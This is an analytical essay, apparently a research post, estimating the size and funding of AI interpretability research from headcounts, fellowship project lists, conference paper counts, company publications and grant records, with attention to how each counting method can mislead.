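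Nanda counted people, while McAleese's estimate of 122 is in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which makes their figures easier to reconcile. For example, 200 people who spend an average of 60% of their working time on interpretability would amount to 120 FTEs. Ho's guess of fewer than 150 full-time researchers is in the same range.

The three figures cover different groups, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. McAleese's includes everyone in safety at Anthropic and nobody at DeepMind, while Nanda's covers only mechanistic work and presumably includes the DeepMind team he leads. The similar totals could therefore be made up of quite different people. The figures do support an order-of-magnitude estimate of somewhere between 100 and a few hundred interpretability researchers within the AI safety community in 2025. They would have to be very far off for the true number to be 1,000.

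McAleese lists other projects for scale, including the Human Genome Project with about 3,000 researchers, and concludes that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. Those figures came from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough. Interpretability would have to grow at least tenfold to be comparable.

The growth rate also suggests that the 2025 figures are now out of date. If interpretability grew by 21% in the year after McAleese's count, the 122 would have become about 148 by late 2026. This projection relies on a growth rate for the whole of technical safety. McAleese's count came out before the DeepMind team's essay, so it can't show whether anyone followed the team's advice.

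### Where new researchers start

Training programmes give more recent evidence. Most pair newcomers with an experienced mentor for a few months of research, and they publish lists of projects before each round. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Pranjal Garg (2026) collected the projects and mentor streams publicly listed by the programmes MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg then labelled each project and stream with its research themes to see which topics the field is prioritising when it trains new researchers.

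Offering a project is like making a bet, because the mentor has decided that it is worth months of supervision, which takes more effort than answering a survey. But mentor streams and projects are different units, and one stream can take several fellows who work on different things, so adding the two together doesn't give a number of people. The labels also depend on the judgement of whoever assigns them, as one of the four lists shows.

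The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) runs three-month projects on AI safety and governance. It listed 137 projects for spring 2026, each with one or more topic tags. Nineteen projects, or 14%, have the tag "mechanistic interpretability". Another six have the tag "developmental interpretability", the study of how models change during training. Including them raises the share to 18%.

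Both percentages depend on what else is on the list, and SPAR also covers subjects such as synthetic DNA screening and US-China relations. Forty-five projects are tagged with biosecurity, governance or policy. The 19 mechanistic projects make up 21% of the other 92, and all 25 interpretability projects make up 27%. The 21% is close to the 20% in McAleese's table, but that may be a coincidence, since the table measures shares of working time rather than of projects.

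SPAR's tags avoid the main problem with McAleese's categories, because a project can have several. One of the 19 trains probes to detect how far ahead a model is planning, and is tagged as both AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Only seven of the 19 are tagged as mechanistic interpretability alone. If SPAR had allowed one tag per project, as McAleese allows one category per organisation, the mechanistic total could have been from seven to 19, or 5% to 14% of the list.

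Some of the tags are also odd. Two of the six projects on developmental interpretability are about making a model's output reproducible, for example by finding out why the same input gives different results on different machines. Neither tries to explain what a model has learned. On the other hand, at least four projects that work with a model's internals have neither interpretability tag:

- One trains an "investigator" model to bring out strange behaviour in another model, and may reward it based on the other model's internal activity.
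- Two use steering vectors to change how models write out their reasoning.
- One develops interpretability methods for models that reason without producing readable text.

Removing the two and adding the four gives 27 of the 137 projects on the list, or 20%. The count relies on judgements about short descriptions, so another reader would probably get a slightly different number.

Comparisons over time are harder because the programme is growing quickly. SPAR (2025) offered just over 80 projects in autumn 2025, nearly double the number in the previous round, and more than 30 were about policy. If that round had also included 19 mechanistic projects, their share would have fallen from 24% to 14% by spring without any mentor leaving interpretability.

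### The change at MATS

Interpretability's dominance was once clearest in the MATS programme. According to the MATS retrospective, 52% of scholars' presentations in the winter 2023–24 cohort featured interpretability research. This is in line with the figures for newcomers that Segerie published a few months earlier. However, "featured" is a loose criterion, and a presentation on evaluations that used one probe might have met it.

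MATS thought the share was too high. According to its retrospective, it planned to move later cohorts away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to support mentors in AI governance. MATS reports that the summer 2024 cohort had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, and that at least four of the mentors worked on governance.

The programme's research tracks don't show whether interpretability's share has fallen since then, or by how much. For summer 2026, applicants chose between empirical research, policy and strategy, technical governance, theory and compute infrastructure. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, which describes the tracks for winter 2027, includes interpretability in the empirical track along with AI control and other work. A large empirical track could therefore contain a lot of interpretability or very little.

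Even a clear fall would be hard to interpret, because MATS partly decides its own mix of projects. It describes its selection process as a "chain of trust", in which advisers select mentors, mentors select scholars, and scholars often select their own projects. MATS received 115 applications from prospective mentors for its Summer 2025 programme. If the advisers prefer mentors in control to mentors in interpretability, the share of interpretability falls even if newcomers' interest in it hasn't changed.

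The applicants have less influence. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. At those odds, someone who would rather work on interpretability has good reason to accept an offer to work on something else. A list of projects more closely reflects mentors' preferences than those of newcomers, which Segerie inferred from the competition for places.

These choices could greatly affect the balance of the field. One MATS cohort is about as large as McAleese's count of FTEs across all ten interpretability organisations. If a fifth of a cohort took up interpretability and stayed, that would add about 24 researchers, or a fifth of McAleese's total.

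### Why a project is not a career

All of this assumes that people keep working on what they did in training, and many probably don't. A fellowship is short, and people use it to find out whether they like a subject. The skills they learn are also useful elsewhere, so someone who has spent ten weeks training probes can easily move to evaluations or control.

The number of fellows working on interpretability can change a lot if they switch subjects after their projects. Suppose 40 of 100 fellows do an interpretability project. If half of those later leave the subject and ten of the other 60 take it up, 30 of the 100 end up in interpretability. A project list would overstate that number by a third, even if it recorded every project correctly.

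The surveys don't record which agenda former fellows work on now, so they can't show how much switching there is. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, which it breaks down by type of employer, publications and funding. MATS acknowledges that the answers come mostly from engaged and successful alumni. The employer categories also overlap. Of 18 respondents from the latest cohort, 94% were at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier AI company. An alumnus at Anthropic could belong in both categories, and could be working on circuits, evaluations or something unrelated to either.

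An earlier survey came slightly closer, finding that 49% of alumni were working or interning on AI alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, according to MATS. But "alignment" is much too broad to show how many of them worked on interpretability. Independent researchers are also easy to miss in a count like McAleese's, which has only a couple of rows for individuals.

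One respondent to that survey had gone on to an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp. Adding up places at MATS and AI Safety Camp counts this person twice, and such double-counting is likely to be worst among people who haven't found a permanent job yet.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* tracks more than 600 former fellows from several programmes through their LinkedIn profiles. This method doesn't depend on who answers a survey, but it includes only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, and fellows are less likely to list less competitive programmes. AI tools extracted the data, and the analyst then judged subjectively who worked in AI safety. The analyst considers the results directional. Sorting the same people by research agenda would be harder, since a job title such as "research engineer" fits almost any agenda.

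## Counts of papers

Counting published papers takes less guesswork than estimating the size of a company's team, because the papers are public. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* introduced the AI Safety Research Tracker in 2026, which covers the 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). Of these, 2,328 were about AI safety. Interpretability was the largest safety topic, with 657 papers, or 28% of the safety papers.

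### How the tracker classifies papers

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and XAI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class covers risks from the most advanced models and from models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In a second stage, each safety paper received one of 17 subdomains and a score for how centrally it addresses safety.

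| Subdomain | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to make a model fail) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check) | 164 | 7% |
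| Eleven others | 267 | 11% |

The first stage strongly affects the count for interpretability because it puts XAI in a different class from safety. A paper on which pixels led a model to diagnose a tumour would probably count as XAI, and one on the circuit that makes a chatbot lie as safety. Many papers fall between the two, and the model classifies them from their abstracts. Interpretability's share of safety papers would rise from 28% to 36% if 300 of the papers classed as XAI belonged with interpretability, and would fall to 21% if 200 of the 657 interpretability papers belonged with XAI.

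A small error rate could also change the safety total, since about 53,500 of the papers are not on safety. If the model wrongly classified 1% of those as safety papers, they would account for about 535 of the 2,328 safety papers, or nearly a quarter. The model may also have missed some safety papers. The tracker publishes the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so readers can look for mistakes, but its introductory post gives no error rate.

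The three conferences accepted nine safety papers in 2019, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 999 in 2026, not yet counting NeurIPS 2026. Safety papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3% of all accepted papers.

Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, the year Segerie complained that interpretability attracted too many people. The 2020–2022 ranking is based on only 105 safety papers.

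The 28% is an average over all eight years, but it mostly describes recent work because the conferences accepted 215 safety papers before 2024 and 2,113 since. If all 215 early papers had been on interpretability, the remaining 442 interpretability papers would make up 21% of the later papers. If none had been, the figure would be 31%. The share since 2024 is therefore between 21% and 31%, though it could have risen or fallen within that period.

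That range is close to the 20% of FTEs in McAleese's headcount. The two sources differ much more on AI control, which has nine papers, or one for every 73 on interpretability, compared with McAleese's ratio of one to 11. This difference probably arises partly because each paper could have only one subdomain. People who work on control also study monitoring, which has 53 papers, and "scheming and deception", which has 34.

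Control researchers may also publish elsewhere. The tracker's makers warn that much safety work appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. They recommend using their data to see how safety has entered mainstream AI research, not to describe the whole safety field.

### Who writes the papers

The tracker's makers also searched the full text of the safety papers for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a verified link to a name on the list, such as an author's employer or a funder in the acknowledgements.

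The linked share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of the 954 papers with available full text, or 16%, in 2026. The number of linked papers grew thirtyfold, but the number without a link grew from four to 804. The makers estimate that they missed about 10% of links to organisations, and correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

This is a problem for headcounts that start from a list of safety organisations, as McAleese's does, because most people who publish safety papers at these conferences seem to work somewhere that such a list would leave out. The number of researchers missed depends on how much work goes into a paper. If 28% of the 804 unlinked papers are on interpretability, that is about 225 papers. They would represent 56 FTEs if each took a quarter of one person's working year, or 225 FTEs if each took a full year. McAleese's total for interpretability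 is 122 FTEs, so in this example his list would miss between about a third and two thirds of the combined workforce.

The example assumes that interpretability papers are as likely as other safety papers to lack a link, which may not be true. It also counts everyone who writes a safety paper as part of the field. Some may write one paper on interpretability and then return to another subject, and a funder counting people committed to AI safety could reasonably leave them out.

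The ranking of organisations depends on how the analyst credits papers. The training programme MATS led the most papers, 48, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If one author is enough for an organisation to get credit, the companies rank highest, with 107 papers for DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. The tracker also used looser criteria for leading a paper for organisations that aren't companies, which raised Mila's total.

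Anthropic's 51 papers cover all safety topics over eight years, although McAleese says the company has more interpretability staff than any other organisation. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own website. For instance, the 2024 study that found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet was never a conference paper.

Acknowledgements give a rough idea of who funds the work. They name Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in ten and the Future of Life Institute in eight. These counts don't show how much money each funder gave, since a large grant may lead to only one paper and a small grant for computing time may be acknowledged in several. Open Philanthropy's 120 papers are only about 5% of the safety papers in the search, so most of the papers either had other funding or didn't name their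 funder.

The tracker's makers conclude that the field should concentrate on improving the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work, not only on adding papers and people. Their counts don't measure quality, so they can't test this advice. The makers considered scoring papers for relevance to catastrophic risk, but found that language models did this poorly.

### Why searches for a phrase fail

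A simpler way to count papers is to search a database for a phrase. *Unboxing the Black Box* searched Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" in April 2025 and found only 24 papers. Its results by year (3 for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024) add up to 35, so the searches must have differed in some way. The phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 1,963 publications for 2024 alone.

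Bianka Kowalska and Halina Kwaśnicka, who wrote the survey, give two reasons such searches fail. The first, which they call "exclusion", is that many relevant papers never use the phrase, because their authors don't know it or their methods are older than the name. Much of the early research also appeared on blogs and forums that academic databases don't index.

The other reason is "broadness". Biologists, physicists and engineers also look for mechanisms, so searching for the phrase also returns papers unrelated to understanding neural networks. Most of the results in PubMed, a medical database, were of this kind, including one that combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of a brain tumour. Adding "neural networks" to the search removed such papers but also some relevant ones, so Kowalska and Kwaśnicka settled on adding "machine learning" instead.

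Counts also depend on the database searched. For *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) searched Google Scholar and a preprint server because recent work often bypasses slow journal publication. *The Guardrail*, a website that uses a language model to sort new preprints daily, could eventually provide a count that depends less on conferences. Mechanistic interpretability is one of its ten main areas, but other interpretability work has no main area of its own.

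Analysts can also look for clusters of related research instead of using search terms. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of scientific publications to do this for interpretability, robustness and reward learning. Analysts still have to decide which clusters count as interpretability.

### One hundred papers in 2025

Another count uses labels taken from the papers themselves. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 80,814 papers that five conferences accepted from 2017 to 2025. Three of these are the tracker's conferences, and the other two are ACL (language research) and CVPR (computer vision). Software picked key phrases from titles and authors' keywords, then merged different versions of the same phrase. The label "mechanistic interpretability" applied to 13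 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025.

The tracker probably found about twice as many interpretability papers in 2025 as the other project. It has 744 safety papers for that year, and about 208 of them were on interpretability if the proportion matched its overall share of 28%. The choice of conferences doesn't explain the difference. The projects have almost the same total for all 2025 papers at the three conferences they both cover, at 12,391 and 12,249, and the other project's two extra conferences should only have raised its count.

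The difference must therefore come mostly from the labels. If a paper uses SAEs to study deception but the only relevant term in its title and keywords is "interpretability", Khanbayov and Kurban put it under a separate label. The tracker's model can identify such a paper from its abstract. But the tracker would exclude some papers with the mechanistic label, such as a study of circuits with no connection to safety.

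The number of papers using the label rose from 27 to 100, much faster than the total number of papers the conferences accepted, which rose 38% from 2024 to 2025. Some of the label's growth may come from authors adopting a fashionable name. If 40 of the 100 papers would have been called just "interpretability" a year earlier, the research itself grew from 27 papers to 60.

Khanbayov and Kurban expect mechanistic interpretability to reach perhaps 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. Even the low end would require it to triple in two years. They base such forecasts on four warning signs, including recent fast growth and a presence at several conferences. When they applied these signs to data from 2022, they identified 71 topics, of which only 19 (27%) had tripled in size by 2025. The method missed the broader label "interpretability", which more than quadrupled after 2022, because the topic was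 too old to count as new.

### How far apart the counts are

Language researchers use a much broader category. The ACL and EMNLP conferences have had a submission track for "interpretability and analysis" since 2020. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, found that the track grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other track that existed in 2020. They include any paper that aims to deepen understanding of how language systems behave or work inside. A study of the questions a model gets wrong could qualify without examining the model's internals.

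The year 2023 is a useful one for comparison because all these sources have a figure for it.

| What the source counts | Source | Papers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Explainable artificial intelligence" in Web of Science | *Unboxing the Black Box* | 1,274 |
| Interpretability and analysis at ACL and EMNLP | Mosbach and colleagues | 160 |
| All AI safety topics at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 101 |
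| "Mechanistic interpretability" label at five conferences | Khanbayov and Kurban | 13 |
| "Mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science | *Unboxing the Black Box* | 9 |

The highest figure is about 140 times the lowest. Two language conferences accepted more papers on interpretability and analysis than the tracker found on all of AI safety at three larger conferences. Most of those language papers presumably wouldn't count as safety research, but their authors may well have the skills for it.

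The right count depends on the question. The tracker comes closest to what a funder needs when comparing interpretability with other safety research. The broader counts are more relevant to Amodei's appeal for more academics to join the field, because they show how many people already do similar work. Counting papers that use the label "mechanistic interpretability" shows how far the name has spread, but it is a poor measure of how much research there is.

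### What companies publish

Conference papers are a poor record of company research, so for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) also searched the companies' websites. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 19 (24%) were about mechanistic interpretability, more than any other topic except improving human feedback, which had 31. None was mainly about AI control.

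These results are out of date, and they were uncertain even in 2024. A coding error excluded relevant papers from the first version of the study, which counted only 61, according to a summary from IAPS, the think tank that published it. In the corrected text, Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 mechanistic papers, although the total elsewhere is 19. If the 12 is right, Anthropic wrote between 63% and 71% of them, so the 24% mostly reflects its priorities.

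Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at DeepMind, checked the data for the area he knew. In a comment on a post by Stein-Perlman (2024), *IAPS*, he reported that about half of DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability output was missing. He also found wrong labels. A language model had assigned those in a first attempt, and the researchers later corrected them by hand, but this would not have added the missing papers. If all seven mechanistic papers from outside Anthropic were DeepMind's and another seven were missing, interpretability's share would be 30%. The search could also have missed papers on other topics, in which case the share might not change much.

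Companies don't publish all their research, and the share they publish may vary by subject. Delaney and colleagues consider mechanistic interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas research on robustness can help attackers. If companies therefore publish more of their interpretability research, counting papers would overstate its share. For example, if they published 80% of their interpretability research but only 40% of their other safety research, the 19 interpretability papers would represent about 24 projects and the other 61 papers about 153. Interpretability's true share would then be about 13%.

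*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers from five companies and six American universities on the safety and reliability of generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The universities produced 795 of them, or 67%. Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers also divided the credit for each paper. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half a paper. By this count, the universities' share was 63%.

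Universities account for only 14% of the interpretability FTEs in McAleese's table. The two figures cover different subjects, and students may write more papers per year of work than company researchers. Still, the gap also suggests that a list of safety organisations misses many academics.

The study's "interpretability and transparency" category includes methods for explaining decisions and building trust, and therefore covers XAI. The tracker classifies XAI as outside safety, so interpretability's shares in the two datasets can't be compared directly.

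Strauss and colleagues also found that OpenAlex, the open database behind most of their data, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they had to collect the company's papers from its website. A count based on OpenAlex alone would have left out Anthropic, the largest interpretability employer in McAleese's table.

There is some evidence that the number of public papers on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind. The *Financial Times* has reported that DeepMind was slowing its research releases to stay ahead of competitors. If so, its paper count could fall even while its research teams stay the same size or grow.

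### What citations add

Counting papers gives a minor result as much weight as a major one. Counting citations partly corrects for this, and it changes how companies compare with universities. In Strauss and colleagues' data, company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities.

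A few papers can dominate citation totals. The data seem to omit the roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters.

Mosbach and colleagues used a measure that depends less on a few famous papers. They paired interpretability and analysis papers with papers from other subfields published in the same year, and counted how often the interpretability and analysis paper had more citations. For 2023, it had more than the machine translation paper in 57% of pairs. They also built a network of 185,384 papers and found that most citations to interpretability and analysis papers came from outside that subfield. This is some evidence against the criticism that such research has little impact on the rest of the field.

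The evidence is limited because a classifier guessed the subfield of most papers in the network. In two checks of how well it recognised interpretability and analysis papers, it was right 78% and 88% of the time. Other subfields also get many of their citations from outside their own field. The researchers also read influential papers from elsewhere in language research and found that these cited interpretability findings but were not driven by them. Most new methods that did build on such findings were less prominent.

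### Blog posts and effort

The DeepMind team and Gao set out their competing views in online posts, so none of these counts includes them. Research results also appear in posts. Arb Research's review includes blog posts as well as papers, but leaves out shared documents, tweets, code repositories and chat servers, where some early work first circulates.

This probably affects some kinds of interpretability more than others. Paper counts may understate pragmatic work, because a quick project that answers one question about one model may suit a blog post better than a conference paper. Conferences are also slow to publish. Researchers did most of the work in the tracker's 2026 papers before the DeepMind essay appeared in December 2025, so those papers can't show whether researchers followed its advice.

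Papers also vary in how much effort they take, so interpretability's share of the work may differ from its 28% share of the tracker's safety papers. If an interpretability paper takes half as much effort as another safety paper, perhaps because a student can do it on a small open model, interpretability's share of the work is 16%. If it takes twice as much, the share is 44%.

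## Grants from foundations and governments

Grant records show what outside donors fund, usually with a name, a date and an amount. In August 2026 Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, launched a public database of these records called Trace. *Announcing Trace* reports that it covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, in over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders to more than 1,800 recipients. The amount that went to interpretability has to be counted separately.

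### How Trace collects grants

Manifund collects most of its data automatically from funders' public lists. It adds other sources, such as the tax returns of American charities, disclosures by recipients, and an older database whose creator warns that nobody has fully checked it. For funders that don't report what they give, Manifund guesses a total and marks it as an estimate. These estimates make the overall total more realistic, but they don't show who received the money, so they can't be used to estimate funding for a single research area.

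Users can break the funding down by cause area, but neither the announcement nor Manifund's notes on its sources give a total for interpretability. AI assigns most of the cause-area labels, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate.

Like McAleese's single categories, even accurate labels would count each grant entirely under one category, although many grants pay an organisation's general running costs. If three of an organisation's ten staff work on interpretability and it receives $1 million, splitting the grant by staff time would count about $300,000 as interpretability funding, while a single label would count either the full $1 million or none of it.

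A better total therefore has to start from the recipients. An analyst would need to:

- list the people and groups who do interpretability, including those at universities
- find every grant to each of them
- estimate how much of each recipient's work is interpretability
- remove duplicates, since one payment can appear in the records of several organisations.

Changes of name, such as Open Philanthropy's to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, make the matching harder.

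Duplicates are also easy to miss. Manifund lists $13,000 in bridge funding from one donor to TransformerLens, a software library for studying models' internals. A separate record lists $30,000 for the same project in July 2025. The smaller sum is probably part of the larger one, but someone adding up both records would get $43,000.

### A partial tally

A few public records allow a first estimate of grant funding. The two largest grants in them are from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* describes a two-year grant for work led by Atticus Geiger, including research, course materials and a mentoring programme. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus* records two grants for the operating expenses of Timaeus, which studies how training data and a model's design determine what the model learns.

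The other grants are much smaller. Several come from Manifund's regranting programme, which gives individuals a budget and lets them choose the recipients. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes three of the programme's early interpretability grants. Longterm Wiki's *6-month salary to build & enhance open-source mechanistic interpretability tooling* lists a Long-Term Future Fund grant for six months of software development.

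| Recipient | Funder | Date or period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Open Philanthropy | January 2025 | $1,557,000 |
| Atticus Geiger's group | Open Philanthropy | Two years | $737,000 |
| Timaeus | Manifund regrantors | August 2023 | $143,000 |
| Bryce Meyer (software tools) | Long-Term Future Fund | April 2023 | $50,000 |
| TransformerLens | Donors on Manifund | July 2025 | $30,000 |
| Joseph Bloom | Manifund regrantors | July 2023 | $25,000 |
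| SAELens and related tools | A donor on Manifund | 2025 | $6,800 |
| Neuronpedia | Manifund regrantors | July 2023 | $2,500 |
| Interpretability workshop at ICML | A donor on Manifund | 2025 | $1,500 |
| Total | | | $2,552,800 |

The grants in this section are awards, since most funders don't publish what they actually pay out. An award can be cancelled or paid over several years. Recipients can also have to return money they have already received, as some people with grants from FTX's charitable fund did after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022.

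The total of about $2.55 million is certainly too low. At $200,000 per researcher per year, it would pay for about 13 person-years of work, while the two university groups in McAleese's headcount alone use 17 person-years annually. Much of the missing money is probably in general grants to universities and training programmes that are not labelled as interpretability funding.

The amounts are also a poor guide to what the grants achieved. Bloom's $25,000 paid for six months of research, during which he released SAELens, a library for training SAEs. He also worked with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Neuronpedia began as a game and became a tool that DeepMind and Anthropic use. But Manifund chose these examples from its past grants while raising money for new ones, so they are likely to be among its best and don't show what another $25,000 grant would achieve.

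### Programmes with an unknown interpretability share

Most of the money is in large programmes that cover many subjects. For example, Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* invited researchers to apply for roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, seven of them under the heading "model transparency". These seven included using probes as monitors and finding features with methods other than SAEs.

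If the money were split equally among all the areas, model transparency would get a third of it, or about $13 million. But Open Philanthropy starred the eight areas it most wanted to fund, and only one of the seven model transparency areas has a star, the one on applying knowledge of a model's internals to useful and realistic tasks. If the money were split equally among the starred areas, model transparency would get $5 million. Both figures are guesses about planned spending. Actual spending depends on who applied and which applications were good.

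The heading is only a rough guide to what counts as interpretability. One of the seven areas under it covers training small models to do more of their reasoning in ordinary language, which would let people read the reasoning without examining the model's internals. A starred area under a different heading, however, uses the structure of a model's internal activity to estimate how often the model will do something very rare.

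Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, has a programme specifically for interpretability. In a 2026 pilot, it offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project, with decisions due that summer. Ten awards would cost between $3 million and $10 million, more than the total tallied above.

Despite its broad name, Schmidt Sciences' pilot required applicants to work on detecting or reducing deception by language models, using methods that outperform those that don't need access to a model's weights. A project to improve how sparse autoencoders are trained was out of scope unless it tested the effect on monitoring or steering. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* also describes a competition in which teams must find deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. Schmidt Sciences' separate programme on trustworthy AI covers some related topics and offers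 up to $5 million per project.

Government money is just as hard to divide. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI under human control. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the fund's first awards and £27 million in available funding. UK AISI's more recent *The Alignment Project* describes over £27 million as awarded, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

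Interpretability is one of the fund's eleven research priorities, according to My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*. An equal split would give it about £2.5 million, but there is little reason to expect one. The three projects UK AISI chose as examples were on an AI system designed to be safe, the economics of incentives, and more predictable training. UK AISI also said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrates. Interpretability is a surprising choice given complaints that it attracts too many people, although the institute may have had particular neglected questions in mind.

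The Alignment Project is only partly government-funded. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences are also among the backers. Adding Schmidt Sciences' total giving to the project's total therefore counts some money twice.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, recommended about $34 million in grants to 89 organisations in 2025. Between $28 million and $31 million of that was for AI. The lower figure includes only organisations that clearly work mainly on AI, and the higher one adds the full grants of those that do some AI work. The same method could produce a range for interpretability, but it would probably be much wider, because more organisations do a little interpretability work than work only on it.

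### How to count the Resolution grant

One grant in 2026 could completely change the tally. In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave Timaeus its first $143,000. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* links this funding to a project on developmental interpretability, and McAleese also classified Timaeus as an interpretability organisation. Timaeus has since joined researchers from UK AISI's Alignment Team in a new non-profit, Resolution, which launched as Sequent.

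According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant consists of a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and Resolution's computing needs. Manifund describes the grant as Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety. Resolution says the grant is for "rigorous alignment research" and doesn't mention interpretability in the announcement.

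What the researchers plan to do is a better guide. At its launch, Resolution listed five areas of interest:

- Scalable oversight.
- Learning theory, which includes Timaeus's mathematical work on how models develop.
- Heuristic arguments, which include explaining what models know and estimating the chance of rare behaviour.
- Game theory.
- Personas, or simple patterns underlying how a model behaves.

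Learning theory has the clearest connection to interpretability because of Timaeus, but heuristic arguments and personas could also include some interpretability work. Game theory and most work on scalable oversight would not normally count as interpretability. Resolution doesn't say how much it will spend on each area, and it expects to start with only some of them.

The table adds different shares of the grant to the $2.55 million from the earlier tally. The second row assumes that the five areas get equal funding and that only learning theory counts. The third uses the founding team's background, since four of its seven named members came from Timaeus.

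| Share of the grant that counts as interpretability | Total with the base only | Total with the conditional money too |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.6 million | $2.6 million |
| One fifth | $24.2 million | $34.6 million |
| Four sevenths | $64.3 million | $94.0 million |
| All | $110.6 million | $162.6 million |

The highest total is more than 60 times the lowest, although every row describes the same grants. Counting everything is too generous because it would classify game theory as interpretability. But counting nothing would drop Timaeus's researchers from the tally when they joined Resolution, even if they carried on with the same work.

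Counting about a fifth of the base seems most reasonable. McAleese's table gives Timaeus eight FTEs, and Resolution aims for a staff of 40 to 80 within two years of its launch. If only those eight worked on interpretability, they would be 10% to 20% of the staff. Staff time may not match spending, though, because Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that automate research. Even a fifth of the base would make up almost 90% of the whole tally, so the total would mostly reflect this guess about Resolution.

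The conditional $52 million belongs in a separate column until Resolution meets the conditions. The base includes a small budget for grants to outside researchers, so some of it may go to other groups. A database that also records those grants will count that money twice.

A total for 2026 alone would be even harder to interpret, because Resolution's announcement doesn't give the length of the grant. If the base is spread over three years, it comes to $36 million a year, but a database that assigns it all to 2026 would show a large rise followed by a steep fall.

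### A few large donors

A single grant can have this much effect because most of the money comes from very few donors. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the main funders, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025. The listed donors together gave about $554 million, so Coefficient's share was roughly 72%. Longview Philanthropy came next with $60 million, followed by SFF with $35 million.

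These figures cover all of AI safety, including policy, and many are best guesses. Some money is counted more than once, for example when one fund gives through another. But such errors are far too small to explain Coefficient's lead.

The same digest expects Coefficient to give $1 billion in 2026, out of a total of about $1.8 billion. Its share would fall to around 56%, mainly because of $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Even so, the three largest donors would provide about 90% of the money, as they did in 2025. (The Longview figure is rough. It comes from doubling the growth in the first half of the year.)

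This concentration makes grants weak evidence of what the field as a whole values. If 50 independent funders each gave 20% of their money to interpretability, that would suggest broad agreement, but when one funder provides most of the money, the same 20% could reflect the judgment of a few people in one office. Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that its list of research areas favoured subjects its evaluators already knew and was not a ranking of the most important ones.

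A large funder can also change the balance quickly. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. A university group that depends on the same funder could lose its funding just as fast if priorities changed.

Regranting spreads funding decisions among more people, but only for small amounts. Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, or 0.5% of what Coefficient gave. Manifund now wants employees of AI companies to put their own money into the programme, and it tested the idea with Leo Gao. If many employees did this, researchers who know interpretability well would have more influence over its funding, though they might also favour the kind of work they do.

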